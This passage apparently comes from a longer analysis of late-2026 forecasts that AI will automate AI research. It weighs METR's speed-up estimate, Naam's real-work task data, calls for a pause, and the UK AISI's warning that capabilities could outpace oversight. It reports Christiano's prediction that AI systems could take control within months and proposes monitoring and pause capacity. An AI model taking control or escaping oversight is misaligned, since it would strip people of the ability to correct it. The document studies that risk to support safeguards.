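"Research taste" is skill in choosing which experiments to run. It is central to the forecast because it could let AI avoid the time researchers spend waiting for results. Most of the simpler methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so Lifland and colleagues think some of the resulting dates could be too late. They also acknowledge that self-reports may overstate productivity, which would make a date based on them too early.

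Most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on what AI companies and their staff report about themselves, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. If those reports are too high, several rows will be wrong together.

The February date also depends on treating an uncertain measurement as exact. Suppose a true speed-up of at least 1.7 would make an estimate like METR's six times as likely as a lower speed-up would. Someone who had put the probability of a speed-up that large at 4% should then raise it to 20%, not to certainty. Lifland and colleagues could reply that the estimate shows their August model was wrong, so its 4% deserves little weight. They looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. They also published quickly and warned readers that the modelling might contain mistakes.

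Others changed their estimates less. Zvi thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now treat an early arrival as the default. He advises making plans that work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

### What AI does in real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks forecasts like these rely too heavily on tests. OpenAI has published month-by-month data on how often its models succeed at tasks of different lengths assigned by its own researchers, and Google has published a similar chart for a single period. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the tools.

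He calculates that an estimate based on test scores would be 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. For OpenAI, the tests would suggest nearly nine hours, while the figure for real work is 16 minutes. If both of those times doubled every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the tests.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own projects. If they were the full ten times faster, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33 times to 3.3 times, and the delay from 20 months to 7.

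Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. The length of the jobs OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. But four months is a short period, and researchers may have handed over harder jobs as the models improved.

Naam's data and METR's findings can both be true of October 2026. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and a model that often fails at an hour's work can still save time if a researcher can quickly spot the failures and try again. But the two readings lead to different forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher would have to choose experiments, run them and judge the results without help, and Naam's data suggest that current models are not close to being reliable enough.

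### Calls for a pause and the British government's reply

Paul Christiano had argued for slowing down before METR's report. After it, he gave three days of talks and an interview in which, according to Zvi, he predicted that AI systems could take control within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until security and alignment are much better. Lifland and colleagues also want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the methods for training one.

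If Christiano's dates are right, any protection that takes more than a year will be late. The remaining options are quick measures and slowing the technology down, so his forecast supports a pause more strongly than Naam's does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed even with Dario Amodei's September call to slow down.

Britain's AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who cited its letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that AI self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Although "highly uncertain", the institute believes capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also warns that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques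 will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Those statements need different amounts of evidence. AISI can justify its doubt that current techniques will work on future systems just by pointing out that nobody has shown they will. The claim about the pace of progress is a forecast, and AISI's uncertainty about it seems justified given METR's wide range and Naam's objections.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes the principles that Burnham wants other governments to accept:

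- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to get the principles into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in July or September, a compact signed at the summit would come two to four months too late, even if it took effect the same day. The principles also do not specify any result that would oblige a developer or government to act.

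Britain can act faster on its own. Burnham is offering AISI's expertise to other countries, and a planned law would make essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The law would help against AI-assisted attacks, but officials would not learn from it how fast AI companies are automating their research. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, wants Britain to consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

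### What to watch before June 2027

The fast reading is that AI will keep accelerating its own development, and the slow reading is that it will remain a useful but unreliable assistant. The two readings predict different results over the next six months. The boundaries in the table are rough.

| Observation | Fast reading | Slow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's test scores, compared with the pace before October 2025 | Stays near 1.9 times or rises | Falls back towards 1.4 times or lower |
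| Length of real job that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time | Rises from 16 minutes to 45 or more | Stays below about 25 minutes |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Approaches half | Levels off not far above a quarter |
| Role of AI in the most important parts of training | Makes major advances without people | Still depends on people to choose experiments and judge results |

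The second row is probably the most useful for outsiders, because the two sides disagree about it and OpenAI already publishes the data. A doubling time of four months would take the figure from 16 minutes to 45 in six months. OpenAI changed its method between its September and November releases, so it would need to report the figure under both methods for a fair comparison.

Test scores are weaker evidence, since the tests are running out of hard tasks and Anthropic's models could be improving more at tests than at research. The evidence in the fourth row would be the most decisive, but only people inside the companies can see it. Evaluators would need continued access to it and permission to publish what they find.

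The February forecast can also be checked soon. If people are still directing AI research at the end of May, that will be evidence against the filtered model, but only weak evidence against methods that point to late 2027. Anthropic's next report should also help, because McCandlish promised in November to analyze how fast the company is progressing and where it stands against its threshold.

### Measures worth taking on either reading

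Companies could publish their best internal models' test scores every month, along with how often those models succeed at real work. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, but the public did not learn until November how such models had changed the trend. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles during a delay of that length. If progress is slower than it appears, the same figures would help companies and governments avoid a false alarm.

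Anthropic could also show the full METR report to AISI in confidence. McCandlish objects to giving rivals a roadmap, and a government institute with good security is not a rival. Officials could then judge the missing evidence themselves and tell the public whether they agree with METR.

Somebody outside the company should decide whether the company has crossed its threshold, and treat an unclear result as a crossing. The first steps after a crossing could be modest, such as tighter security around training methods and closer monitoring of agents used in research. Both would also protect against ordinary theft and the kind of break-in that happened in July. Work on the slowest parts of security should not wait for this decision.

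The case for pausing now depends more on which reading of the evidence is right than the case for building the ability to pause does. Suppose a reliable way to stop frontier training would cost $1 billion to build and would prevent a quarter of a possible $100 billion loss. It would be worth building if the chance of that loss were above 4%. If a six-month halt cost $20 billion and prevented half of the same loss, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 40%. A sceptic who puts the chance at 5% should therefore support building the ability to pause but not pausing now, while a forecaster who puts it at 60% should support both.
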